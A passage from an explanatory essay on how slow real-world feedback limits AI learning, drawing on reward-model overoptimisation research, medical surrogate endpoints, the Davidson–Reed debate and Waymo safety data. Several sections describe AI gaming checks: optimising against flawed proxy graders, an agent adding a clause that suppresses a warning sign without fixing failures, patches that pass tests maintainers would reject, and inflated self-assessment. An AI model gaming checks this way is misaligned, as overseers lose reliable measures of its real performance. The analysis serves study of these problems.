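Let *d* be the distance between the optimised model and the original one. (Technically, it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The gain in the gold score closely followed

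best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The α term represents the early improvement and the β term the growing harm from the proxy's errors. Setting the derivative to zero shows where to stop. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), exactly half the distance at which the whole gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning it peaks at about 37% of that distance.

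Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, allowed more improvement before the gold score fell. But a developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell when the gold score has peaked. The contract agent's developer would need real results to find the peak. The developer could save ten versions from different stages of training and have each sign 30,000 real contracts at the same time. At 100,000 contracts a day, signing takes three days and the last results arrive on about day 93. The developer would then know roughly when to stop training, but only for that grader and training method.

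To prevent the decline, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several proxies and scored each answer by the lowest of their scores, or lowered its score when the proxies disagreed. This practically eliminated the decline for best-of-*n*, and did the same for reinforcement learning when combined with a small penalty on *d*. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models reduce the problem without removing it, because all the models in a group can make the same mistakes.

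*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found a similar decline in methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Answer quality often started to fall before the model had gone through the training data once.

How bad the decline gets also depends on the proxy's largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a proxy makes huge overestimates often enough, a system can reach an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than before training, even with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. If very large errors are rare enough and unrelated to real quality, strong optimisation improves the real result. So a contract grader that is slightly wrong about everything may be safer to train against than one that is usually right but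 gives a perfect score to one disastrous clause.

### Early signs in medicine

Medical researchers have decades of experience with quick checks, which they call surrogate endpoints. These are early measurements, such as blood pressure, that stand in for results patients care about, such as strokes. Some have worked well. Several kinds of drug lower blood pressure in different ways and also prevent strokes, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one drug's mechanism. For HIV, US regulators came to accept the amount of virus in the blood after 24 or 48 weeks as evidence that a drug works. Otherwise, companies might have had to wait years to see how many patients developed AIDS or died.

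The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the classic case of a quick check failing to predict the slow result. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting to prevent deaths. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the results of testing two of these drugs against a dummy pill.

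| Group | Patients | Deaths after ten months on average | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Dummy pill | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

Before the comparison began, the researchers tried the drugs on each patient and admitted only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Every patient in the table had therefore passed the quick check, yet those who kept taking the drugs died more than twice as often as those who did not. The extra beats were a real sign of danger, but the drugs could also cause fatal rhythm disturbances, which measuring the extra beats did not reveal.

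A surrogate that works for one drug can also fail for another. Statins lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Torcetrapib also lowered LDL, by about 25%, and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by 72%. Yet *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported 93 deaths among patients taking it and 59 in the comparison group. A surrogate can fail in the same way when a company replaces its contract agent. A warning sign that predicted the failures of earlier versions is good evidence about a new version that fails in the same ways, but much weaker evidence about one that works differently.

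### Combining several early signs

Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which doctors could measure long before the deaths. A forecast that combined cholesterol and blood pressure would have made the drug look less promising, but it might still have missed much of the harm.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a general way to combine early signs. Suppose *S* is a set of early signs and *Y* is the slow result. The method has two steps:

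1. Use old records, in which both are known, to estimate the average slow result for each combination of early signs. This estimate, *h*(*S*) = E[*Y* | *S*], is the surrogate index.
2. Run a new experiment, collect only the early signs, and compare the average of *h*(*S*) in the treated group with its average in the control group.

The difference equals the effect on the slow result if two main assumptions hold. First, the treatment must affect the slow result only through the early signs, so that once we know the signs, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help us predict the result. Second, the relation between signs and results must be the same in the old records and the new experiment. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years from the first year and a half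 of employment rates, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of an estimate from the full nine years of data.

The contract agent's index could use a single sign, whether the supplier has failed to book production time by day 10. Suppose this warning appears for nine in ten contracts that later go wrong, and for 1% of sound ones. At the present failure rate, a contract with the warning has an 8.3% chance of going wrong, and one without it has a chance of about 1 in 9,900. If a new version receives the warning on only 0.1% of its contracts, the index predicts a failure rate of

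0.001 × 0.083 + 0.999 × (1/9,900) ≈ 1 in 5,400.

In the old records, 1 in 9,900 contracts without a warning failed. The index would therefore predict that failure rate, just short of the company's target, even if the new version never received a warning. To predict a lower rate, the company would need more signs that separate the safest contracts from the rest.

The key assumption is also easy to break. An agent trained to avoid the warning could learn to add a clause requiring suppliers to book production time within a week, even if they have no materials. The warning would disappear and the index would predict a tenfold improvement, but just as many deliveries would fail. The same assumption failed in CAST, because the drugs affected patients' survival by a route other than the extra beats.

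### What an early sign saves the contract agent

Without a simulator or an early sign, the company needs about 270 days for two learning rounds and the final test. Suppose the warning on day 10 catches nine in ten of the current failures, and engineers immediately fix all of those without adding new faults. The failure rate would then fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 after 10 days instead of 90, reducing the total to about 190 days.

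Of 30,000 contracts, the warning would flag about 27 that were going to fail and 300 that were not. On day 10 nobody could be sure which were which, so the engineers might also change clauses that had done no harm.

Like the simulator, the warning can't shorten the second round or replace the final test, because the remaining failures are the ones it misses. It caught 90% of the old agent's failures, but the engineers have since removed every failure that triggers it, so it catches none of the new agent's. The new agent would trigger no warnings whether or not it met its target. If the warning still caught 90% of failures, about 33,300 contracts without a warning would be enough to show that the agent meets the target, and the company would have the answer on day 10.

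After that, the warning is still useful as an alarm. If a later version makes a mistake that delays suppliers in 1 of every 1,000 contracts, a company signing 1,000 contracts a day finds out after about 10 bad contracts instead of 90.

An accurate simulator that reproduces nine in ten failures reduces the total to about 180 days, saving 90 days compared with the warning's 80. A company with both might save 170 days, depending on which failures each one catches.

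| Method | Failure rate before any slow learning round | Slow learning rounds still needed | Total with final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 270 days |
| Warning on day 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 190 days |
| Simulator | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 180 days |
| Both, catching the same failures | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 180 days |
| Both, catching failures independently | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 100 days |

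If the warning and the simulator catch the same failures, the warning saves no time once engineers have finished with the simulator. Some overlap is likely, because the company would probably design both around the failures it already knows. But the warning depends on what real suppliers do, so it might catch a failure caused by something nobody thought to simulate, such as a port strike.

The company could estimate the overlap from its past mistakes. If the simulator reproduces 27 of 30, engineers can check whether the warning appeared for the other three. Even if it appeared for all three, the share of simulator-missed failures that the warning catches could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, because a warning with that rate would catch three out of three about 5% of the time. At that rate, the agent would still fail about once in 16,000 contracts after the company used both methods, and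 would have a 15% chance of passing the final test.

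## Whether better learning methods reduce the need for real-world experience

The estimates for the contract agent assume that engineers need to study about 30 serious mistakes in each slow learning round, and that each round cuts the failure rate tenfold. A better learning method might need only one failed contract instead of 30, and might cut the failure rate further by correcting a whole family of related mistakes from one example. Davidson expects automated researchers to find such methods inside a data centre, after which an AI could learn most jobs from little real-world data. Reed doubts that automated researchers could find such methods there, and thinks the data needed to learn most jobs would still be missing.

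### Why Reed thinks practice is unavoidable

The unevenness of AI abilities suggests to Reed that AI becomes good at whatever it gets to practise. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Much recent progress has come from practice environments, in which a model attempts a task and a program scores the result. At Mechanize, which builds these environments, one engineer spends about a week making one that corrects a single observed weakness.

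Reed argues that for most jobs, AI companies have nothing similar to practise on. The internet contains a great deal of advice about negotiation but few step-by-step records of people negotiating. Code is an exception, because programmers have put the work itself online. Training a model on writing about a job is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion. Claude writes persuasive strategy advice for it but isn't very good at playing it.

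Reed therefore doesn't expect better sample efficiency to help with most jobs, since a learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. But Reed admits that the claim about what AI companies lack is partly a guess.

An isolated laboratory would also struggle to tell whether its models were improving. Suppose Claude 8 designs a new algorithm to make Claude 9 better at winning elections. The laboratory can run its own test, but a higher score might mean only that Claude 9 is better at the test, much as AI-written patches can pass software tests even when human maintainers would reject the patches. Reed applies the same reasoning to continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while it works. The laboratory would need to try two continual learning algorithms on varied real problems to choose the better one. Reed therefore expects superintelligence outside coding to come from wide deployment,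 or from AI companies building their own factories and businesses.

### Davidson's distinction between networks and learning methods

In the reply for Forethought, Davidson accepts that trained networks transfer poorly. For example, a network trained on chess is useless at Go. But the method that trained it works for both games, and Davidson thinks the dispute is about methods. Researchers developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, but people now use it to learn string theory.

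Davidson sees several ways to make learning more efficient. Researchers could improve training from scratch, look for an entirely new approach, or have an AI generate practice material from a small amount of real data. They could also build on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its input without any change to its network. Davidson is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency, but expects that some combination of these methods will.

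To find a method that works outside the data centre, Davidson proposes a loop:

1. Develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics.
2. Test it on digital tasks that played no part in its development, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or an awkward government IT system, and on a few real-world tasks.
3. Revise the method and repeat until it transfers well.

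This directly answers Reed's point about continual learning, since the held-out tasks are the varied problems that Reed says a laboratory would lack. Dwarkesh Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) suggests similar measures, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or how quickly an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

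Tests on held-out tasks are harder to game than a fixed benchmark, provided the tasks stay new. If automated researchers try 10,000 methods and keep the one that scores best on 50 held-out tasks, they have in effect trained on those tasks and need new ones to measure how good the method is. This problem looks manageable for digital tasks, which are easy to make, but real-world tasks with slow results are much harder to replace.

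Reed and Davidson both appeal to evolution. Reed says human learning evolved because our ancestors faced a wide range of real problems. Davidson says humans can learn algebra even though evolution didn't select for it, so a company that deliberately tests for transfer should do better. Neither mentions how slow the feedback was. Evolution selected on survival and reproduction, which take years to show. The human example is therefore good evidence that a learning method can transfer to new subjects, but it doesn't show that a method chosen for its performance on quick tasks will handle slow ones.

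### The two slowdowns that Davidson grants

Davidson expects a shortage of suitable data to slow the software intelligence explosion in two ways.

One is what he calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist yet, and a model that learns inefficiently will not learn the new design from one write-up. AI systems doing research might therefore match humans when using existing techniques but fall behind when using techniques they invented. They could write the missing material themselves, but that takes effort and computing power.

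The other slowdown begins when training data reaches the level of the best human work. Until then, companies can improve their data by filtering out poor material or paying experts. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Beyond that level, people can't supply better examples, so AI has to create them. Davidson thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving the problem. He also notes that data in many fields has been nearing the human level for some time, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

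He would be surprised if the two together made the explosion take more than twice as long. He also argues that they would not stop it from accelerating, because they lengthen every step by roughly the same proportion. Suppose the first step takes six months and each later step takes half as long as the one before, so the whole series takes 12 months. If every step takes 50% longer, the series takes 18 months and still accelerates.

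A feedback delay would add a fixed time to each step instead of a percentage. If each step also required a 90-day wait for a real result, no step could take less than three months, and the first ten steps would take about 42 months instead of 12. Davidson reasonably leaves this delay out for AI research, where most results come quickly, so his estimate of at most a doubling accounts for shortages of data but not for slow results.

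### How well learning methods have transferred so far

Researchers have tested part of Davidson's claim by having a computer search for the learning rule, the formula that turns experience into changes in a network. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a search that used only toy problems. Networks trained with the resulting rule could also learn to play Atari video games, which are far more complex, though their scores were modest.

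Rules found this way still did worse in unfamiliar settings. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) reports that the choice of practice problems makes a large difference. When the researchers generated grid puzzles on which the current rule did especially badly, the search produced a rule that was much better at Atari than the 2020 rule, even though the search still used no Atari games.

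A later search used 57 Atari games. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting learning rule outperformed the best human-designed rules on those games and also worked on games the search had not used. Google DeepMind then added two more families of games to the search, which produced a stronger rule, and tried that rule on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were new to it.

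These experiments support Davidson on the main point, since a learning rule can transfer to games that look nothing like the ones in which it was discovered. They also support Reed's view that variety matters. But all the tests were computer games, in which a player can restart at once and try thousands of times. No one has yet shown that a rule discovered this way can learn a job in which it takes months to find out whether each decision was right.

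Results from small experiments can also fail to hold in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses techniques that barely help a small training run but greatly help a large one. In his invented example, a technique saves 10% at small scale and makes training four times as efficient at large scale. Researchers who tested it only in small, quick experiments might discard it. Davidson concludes that this counts against a software intelligence explosion, but probably only slightly.

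### How much data AI still needs

Today's models need far more data than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is about 50,000 to a million times as much.

Larger models learn more from each example, but not nearly enough to close this gap. According to the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, a model's prediction error is

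*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. If a developer has divided a fixed computing budget between *N* and *D* in the best way, then making the model infinitely large removes the middle term and reduces the data needed for the same error by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5. Patel concludes that people must be learning in a fundamentally more efficient way.

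The comparison is somewhat unfair because people also learn from sight, sound and touch, and are born with whatever evolution has built in. Patel replies that people who are both blind and deaf still develop general intelligence, and that the human genome is far too small to store a trained network. More importantly, the contract agent starts with prior training. A model trained on trillions of words can often learn an unfamiliar notation from one example, so what matters is how much extra experience it needs for a new job.

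The evidence on whether algorithms are becoming more efficient is mixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of the public training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. This fits Reed's suspicion that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. But Patel and Han measured savings in computing power, not in data, and they warn that large models may benefit less from careful filtering. They add that automated researchers could do much of this filtering, because they can quickly test which data produces a better model.

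Progress in 2026 has been faster. OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the models' prediction error (log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A model can improve on this measure because it is bigger, has more or better data, or learns more from the same data. The acceleration is therefore consistent with a jump in sample efficiency but doesn't establish one.

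The clearest gains in sample efficiency have come from systems that practise in a learned model of their environment. EfficientZero, which Davidson cites, learns a model of an Atari game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of real play, it scored above the human benchmark on a typical game. It uses much more computation per hour of experience, which would be a worthwhile trade for a company with many chips but few failed contracts to learn from.

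### Learning on the job

A purchasing employee who signs a bad contract usually learns not to repeat the mistake. Most AI models can't yet learn this way, because their networks stay fixed after training and they carry over only what someone writes down for them. Patel (2025) regarded this as the main obstacle to replacing office workers. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI company could train a model to do that, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's next task will be different again. People learn hundreds of such details without a training programme for each.

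Patel thought then that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve the problem. He changed his mind in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it advanced in mathematics. AI solved famous problems by persistently trying combinations of known ideas, and Patel thinks most advances in machine learning are made the same way. Researchers can test a new training method by running it, without a deep theory of why it works.

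How well reinforcement learning generalises remains uncertain. Patel notes that companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and now use them in many other fields. But he also observes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. Davidson thinks generalisation has been fairly limited so far. If it stays limited, he thinks companies may have to build practice data for most parts of AI research, which could significantly delay the start of the explosion.

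*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces comments by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who sees the gap between humans and AI as a matter of degree. Greenblatt suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that AI is worse at both. It learns less from each adjustment, and its judgement of its own work becomes unreliable when training rewards it for judging that work favourably.

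The ability to judge your own work is especially important when results are slow. An experienced buyer can reread a contract the day after signing it and realise that a clause was a mistake. If the contract agent could do this dependably, it could learn from many bad contracts without waiting for the delivery date. But this would still be a quick check, and the agent would miss any failure it did not know how to recognise.

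### Learning more from each observation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is a well-known argument that intelligence can replace a great deal of evidence. In the story, the average person on Earth has an IQ of 140. The stars begin to change brightness, one star per second, in a pattern that people can read as binary. The message ends after about seven weeks and 4.2 million bits. It is a single picture of a different universe, and the next picture arrives ten years later.

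Humanity spends the ten years on analysis and has two main theories left. The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to rule out one of them. The third picture leads to a major revision of the other, the fourth adds little, and later pictures look as expected. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near fully using the available evidence. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame.

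The story also shows that thinking can't always replace new data. Earth's best minds worked for ten years without settling which theory was right, and the next picture settled it almost at once. Humanity had to wait for new pictures only two or three times to learn another universe's physics, but it couldn't skip those waits. At the end of the story, people escape the aliens' slow world by tricking them into building tiny machines that work much faster, which shortens the delay.

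Yudkowsky acknowledges two theoretical limits. One bit of evidence can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and evidence that has no correlation with a quantity carries no information about it. A physicist's reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), argues that the second limit matters more in practice. Two apples falling side by side attract each other far too weakly for a webcam to detect, and a light breeze would hide the effect. To measure the attraction between two objects, Henry Cavendish had to build a special apparatus that shielded them from the wind. After 2,000 frames of webcam video, another frame adds almost no information.

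The physicist argues against a stronger claim than the one in the story, since Yudkowsky wrote only that a superintelligence would consider general relativity, perhaps without preferring it. But the reply's own illustrations support its point. Its pictures of an apple and grass are computer graphics, made by software that contains no theory of relativity, so nobody could have learned from them whether the theory is true.

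Both limits apply to the contract agent. If the company records only whether each contract was sound or seriously bad, a contract with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure provides about 0.011 bits of information on average. A thousand contracts provide about 11 bits, barely enough even for a perfect reasoner to identify one faulty clause among a thousand. When the agent improves to one failure in 10,000 contracts, a thousand outcomes provide only about 1.5 bits.

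A better learner would look at much more than a contract's outcome. It could read the supplier's emails, compare production schedules, and notice that one delivery arrived a day before the factory would have run out of parts. The company's records list that contract as sound, but the agent may learn as much from this near miss as from a failure. The number of serious mistakes therefore doesn't set a firm limit on how fast the agent can learn. However, if a supplier's only factory has a weakness that doesn't appear in its emails, schedules or past deliveries, even a perfect reasoner couldn't discover it from those records.

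### Needing fewer examples and needing fewer waits

A better learning method can reduce either the number of mistakes the contract agent needs to see in each round or the number of rounds. The table compares the two, assuming no simulator and no early warning. All totals include the final test.

| Learning method | Total at 1,000 contracts a day | Total at 100,000 contracts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mistakes per round, failures cut tenfold | 630 days | 270 days |
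| 1 mistake per round, failures cut tenfold | 310 days | 270 days |
| 30 mistakes per round, failures cut a hundredfold | 240 days | 180 days |
| 1 mistake per round, failures cut a hundredfold | 210 days | 180 days |
| Reaches 1 in 100,000 from old records alone | 120 days | 90 days |

If the AI can learn from 30 times fewer mistakes, the company saves most of a year at 1,000 contracts a day but almost nothing at 100,000 a day. At the higher volume, the many copies already produce plenty of mistakes to learn from, and the company spends nearly all its time waiting for feedback. Sample efficiency in this narrow sense therefore helps in the same way as running more copies.

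It would still be valuable to a company that can't pool its results with others. Davidson expects many firms to refuse to share their data freely, and suggests that an AI company could train a separate model on each firm's records and let only that firm use it. Each model would then be trained on only one firm's contracts, as in the middle column.

To shorten the wait, a method must correct more of the agent's faults in each round or learn enough before the first contract. Davidson's examples show that one method can learn many subjects, sometimes from little data, but they don't establish that it can do either of these things. A system that learns chess or Go finds out who won at the end of each game, and a language model sees the next word immediately, so the examples don't show how many slow results in a row a method would need. Davidson guesses that AI will automate most work in competitive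 industries within a year of the explosion. That is enough time for about four 90-day waits but not for a three-year clinical trial, so for work like that the AI would have to learn almost everything from existing records.

Developers could extend his test to cover delay. They could take 20 years of old contracts, give a learning method only what a buyer would have known on each date, and reveal the outcomes in their original order. The method would process 20 years of feedback in an afternoon, and developers could count how many 90-day waits it needed to reach a given failure rate. The main weakness is that old records contain only the outcomes of contracts people signed. If the method chooses a clause that nobody used, the records can't show what would have happened.

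Reed's examples have a different weakness, because missing data need not be slow to collect. Reed doubts that an AI could design a better military drone without watching its first prototypes crash, but a prototype can crash on its first day of flight. If nobody has recorded how people negotiate supply contracts, a company can start recording now. After a few months it will have some data, and sample efficiency will matter again. To show that missing experience limits speed, Reed would have to show that it comes only from many slow attempts, each of which must wait for the result of the last. Winning a presidential election is an example, since a candidate who loses must wait four years to try again, but few jobs are so slow.

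The strongest point for Reed's side is that the tasks themselves may change as AI spreads through the economy, an idea credited in a footnote to the AI researcher Herbie Bradley. If suppliers kept adapting to each corrected version of the contract agent, even a very efficient learner would need new 90-day waits for as long as the agent stayed in use. Neither Reed nor Davidson offers evidence of how often this would happen.

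Continual learning also makes the final test harder to interpret. If the agent updates itself every night, it will have changed 90 times before the result of a contract arrives. The company can freeze the agent for the 90 to 120 days of the test, but then the agent learns nothing during that time. The company could instead test a frozen copy while another copy keeps learning, and put each new version into service only after it has passed. The agent in service would then always be at least 90 days behind the copy that is still learning.

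## Driverless cars as a test of the estimate

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of an AI system learning a job in which mistakes can kill, and they are a useful check on the estimates for the contract agent. However, a crash is usually obvious within seconds, while a bad contract takes 90 days to show. The history of driverless cars is therefore good evidence about how long it takes to collect enough cases and how fast a developer can safely expand, but weak evidence about how much the wait for each result slows development.

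### How many miles a test would take

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly. If nobody died during the test, 275 million miles would be enough for 95% confidence, which matches the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any Kalra and Paddock knew of at the time, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

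Finer comparisons take much longer. The table gives their results for deaths and for reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures during the test) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
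| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show how deadly the cars were before their release, and recommended adding simulation and pilot studies. But the time test-driving takes depends on the size of the fleet. Because each result arrives almost at once, 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, but nobody would allow that many unproven cars on public roads.

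### From 55 cars to 271 million miles

Waymo began as Google's driverless-car project. Between 2009 and 2015 the project's cars, which eventually numbered 55, drove about 1.3 million miles, usually with a trained operator ready to take over. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that Chris Urmson, who once led the project, had hoped driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. Waymo's growth came later than that, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

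EVMagz reported that the cars had driven 96 million miles with no human driver by June 2025. The total was more than 220 million by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 271.3 million by the end of June, according to Waymo, so the cars drove almost two-thirds of those miles in the last 12 months. They drove about 51 million miles in the last quarter. At that pace, they cover in little more than two days the distance the early fleet drove in six years, and 275 million miles take about 16 months instead of 12.5 years.

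Waymo carried passengers without waiting for such a test. It approves each new version based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the risk is acceptable. The miles driven on public roads then help show whether the approvals were justified.

Simulation is an important part of this process. By February 2026 the cars had driven nearly 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. That month Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Most developers had trained their simulators only on recordings from their own cars. Genie 3 was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, so Waymo's engineers can create scenes that none of its cars has encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road, or a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. They can also replay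 a recorded drive and see what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

Two months later, an empty Waymo drove into high water in San Antonio, and the company updated its whole fleet, according to Slotkin's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. Waymo may not have tested that version of the software on simulated floods, or the simulated water may have differed too much from real water.

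### What the miles show about injuries

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles.

| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% |

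The Waymo counts come from crash reports that the company must send to the federal safety regulator, and they include crashes that other drivers caused. The human figures come from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for how much its cars drive in the more dangerous parts of each city. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported, but makes no such correction for serious injuries. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data.

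The comparison group is all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones in old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury insurance claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Another limitation, raised by analysts and reported in Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

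Even so, the difference in serious crashes doesn't look like luck. Waymo had three, where we would expect 58 at the human rate. If we treat that rate as exact, these counts imply a true reduction of between 85% and 99%. Waymo has done what Kalra and Paddock thought feasible for injuries, although most of the evidence came from trips with paying passengers.

### What they cannot yet show about deaths

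Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who supports driverless cars, reports that two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos, and that the Waymo was not at fault in either. At the average US rate, about three people would have died in 271 million miles. A fleet as deadly as that average would have two deaths or fewer 43% of the time, so the record is very little evidence of whether Waymos are safer than average. The comparison is also rough because the US average includes freeways and country roads.

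The billions of miles in Kalra and Paddock's table are for showing an improvement of only 20%, so the evidence may take less time to gather for a much safer fleet. If there are no more deaths, Waymo could claim a lower death rate than the US average with 95% confidence after about 580 million miles, which it would reach around the end of 2027 at its current pace. A third death would delay this by about eight months.

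Until then, Waymo has to rely on indirect evidence. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only software would cause.

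The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because smaller groups would give weaker statistics, and points out that most of the miles are recent. A version that stayed in service for a month would drive about 17 million miles. At the fleet's average rate it would have about 11 injury crashes, so Waymo would probably notice if a new version had them at twice that rate. But even human drivers would have only three or four serious crashes and about 0.2 deaths over that distance, so road data alone can't show how deadly any one version is.

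Pooling also makes improvement hard to see. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, and the figure was still 82% after 271 million. By this measure, the last 100 million miles can't have been much safer than the earlier ones. One possible reason is that other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes, which no software could avoid. Waymo also added Atlanta to the comparison during this period.

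### Faults that appear only at scale

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on US 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol cars, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department noted that cars had kept driving into construction zones despite the steps Waymo took after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo had already recalled its software and suspended freeway driving in June.

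This time Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It then issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The cars had entered closed lanes 11 times, and Waymo had no final fix, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

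Slow feedback doesn't explain this failure, since the error is apparent as soon as a car enters a closed lane. More likely, closures are uncommon and differ from one another, so a correction based on those in May did not cover those in the autumn. The good injury record did not reveal the problem because it covers only surface streets.

Like copies of the contract agent, Waymo's cars have the same faults, so the company had to recall all 4,488 of them. But a working fix can also reach every car almost at once.

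Other faults appear only when many cars run the same software. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked a remote worker for confirmation before driving on. A single car would probably have got an answer quickly, but the whole fleet sent requests faster than the staff could clear them, and groups of cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions, with no crashes or injuries. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a less serious example, in which Waymos gathered in a parking lot honked at each other in the middle of the night.

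The contract agent could cause a similar jam if it refers doubtful clauses to a human and a port strike makes thousands of clauses doubtful on the same morning. A test on 100 contracts would not reveal the problem.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation

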